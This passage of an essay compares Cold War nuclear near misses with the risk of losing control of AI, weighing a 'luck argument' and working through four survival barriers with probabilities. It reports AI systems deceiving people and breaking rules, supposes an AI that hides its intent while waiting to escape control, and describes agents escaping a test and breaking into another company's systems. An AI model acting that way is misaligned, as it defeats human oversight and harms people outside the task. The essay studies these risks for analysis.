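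Another similarity between nuclear winter and a loss of control over AI may matter more. Nuclear winter would starve the country that struck first, even if its enemy never fired back, and an AI that escaped human control would similarly endanger the country that built it. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to be careful, even if no rival threatened it.

Such self-restraint works only if leaders believe in the danger and fear it more than they fear losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by communism as worse than nuclear war. They worry that officials could reason the same way about AI and accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it if the alternative was falling behind.

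### Does the luck argument need less than the survival argument?

Much of what restrained the superpowers is weaker or missing for AI, especially for a misaligned AI, so the survival argument, which depends on those restraints, is weaker too. The luck argument may seem to carry over more easily, because it appears to need only organisations that make mistakes. AI companies certainly make mistakes, and their systems have the features that Charles Perrow thought made accidents inevitable, since AI agents interact in ways nobody planned and act faster than people can follow.

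One lesson carries over easily. The false alarms showed that competent organisations with every reason to be careful still make dangerous errors, and that their backups can fail together. We can expect the same of AI companies without assuming that AI is like a missile.

But the luck argument concludes that disaster was close, and organisations can make mistakes without coming close to disaster. Petrov's alarm was frightening because thousands of nuclear warheads existed and everyone knew what they could do. Whether AI poses any comparable danger is the point in dispute. Röhrlich cites critics who say there is "no hard scientific evidence" that AI poses an existential risk comparable to the nuclear one. This is the best objection to applying the luck argument to AI, because it holds even if everything the argument claims about human error is true.

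Cappelen and colleagues provide a way to see how much depends on this. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
3. Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Disaster happens only if all four barriers fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the others have failed, the risk is about 6%. Human error mainly affects bans and oversight. If organisations always failed at both, the risk would rise to 25%. If the chance that a powerful AI would have dangerous goals were 2% instead of 50%, the risk would be 0.25% with organisations that succeed half the time and 1% with organisations that always fail.

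In both cases, bad organisations make the risk four times as high. The history of nuclear near misses may help us estimate that factor, but it can't help us choose between 25% and 1%, because that depends on how AI systems work. The two questions aren't fully separate, since careless developers are also more likely to produce an AI with dangerous goals.

People who find the luck argument convincing for AI therefore need separate evidence that the technology is dangerous enough. Rendall and colleagues offer some, including examples of current systems deceiving people and breaking rules meant to constrain them. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. This evidence does not depend on the Cold War comparison.

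The two technologies also differ in what happens after a mistake. A missile can't be called back, so the Cold War's warning systems had to catch every serious error before launch. After most AI failures so far, developers have been able to fix the system and try again, which gives them far more practice than nuclear commanders had. That practice is useful only if small failures resemble a catastrophic one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to keep control of a superintelligence, and a system waiting for an opportunity to escape control might cause no trouble beforehand.

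In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Some people will see this as a near-catastrophe, and others as a failure that people survived and could learn from. As with the Cold War's false alarms, the choice between these readings depends on how much further the incident could have gone. Investigators of a false missile warning knew that the worst outcome was nuclear war, but investigators of an AI incident also have to estimate what the worst outcome could have been.
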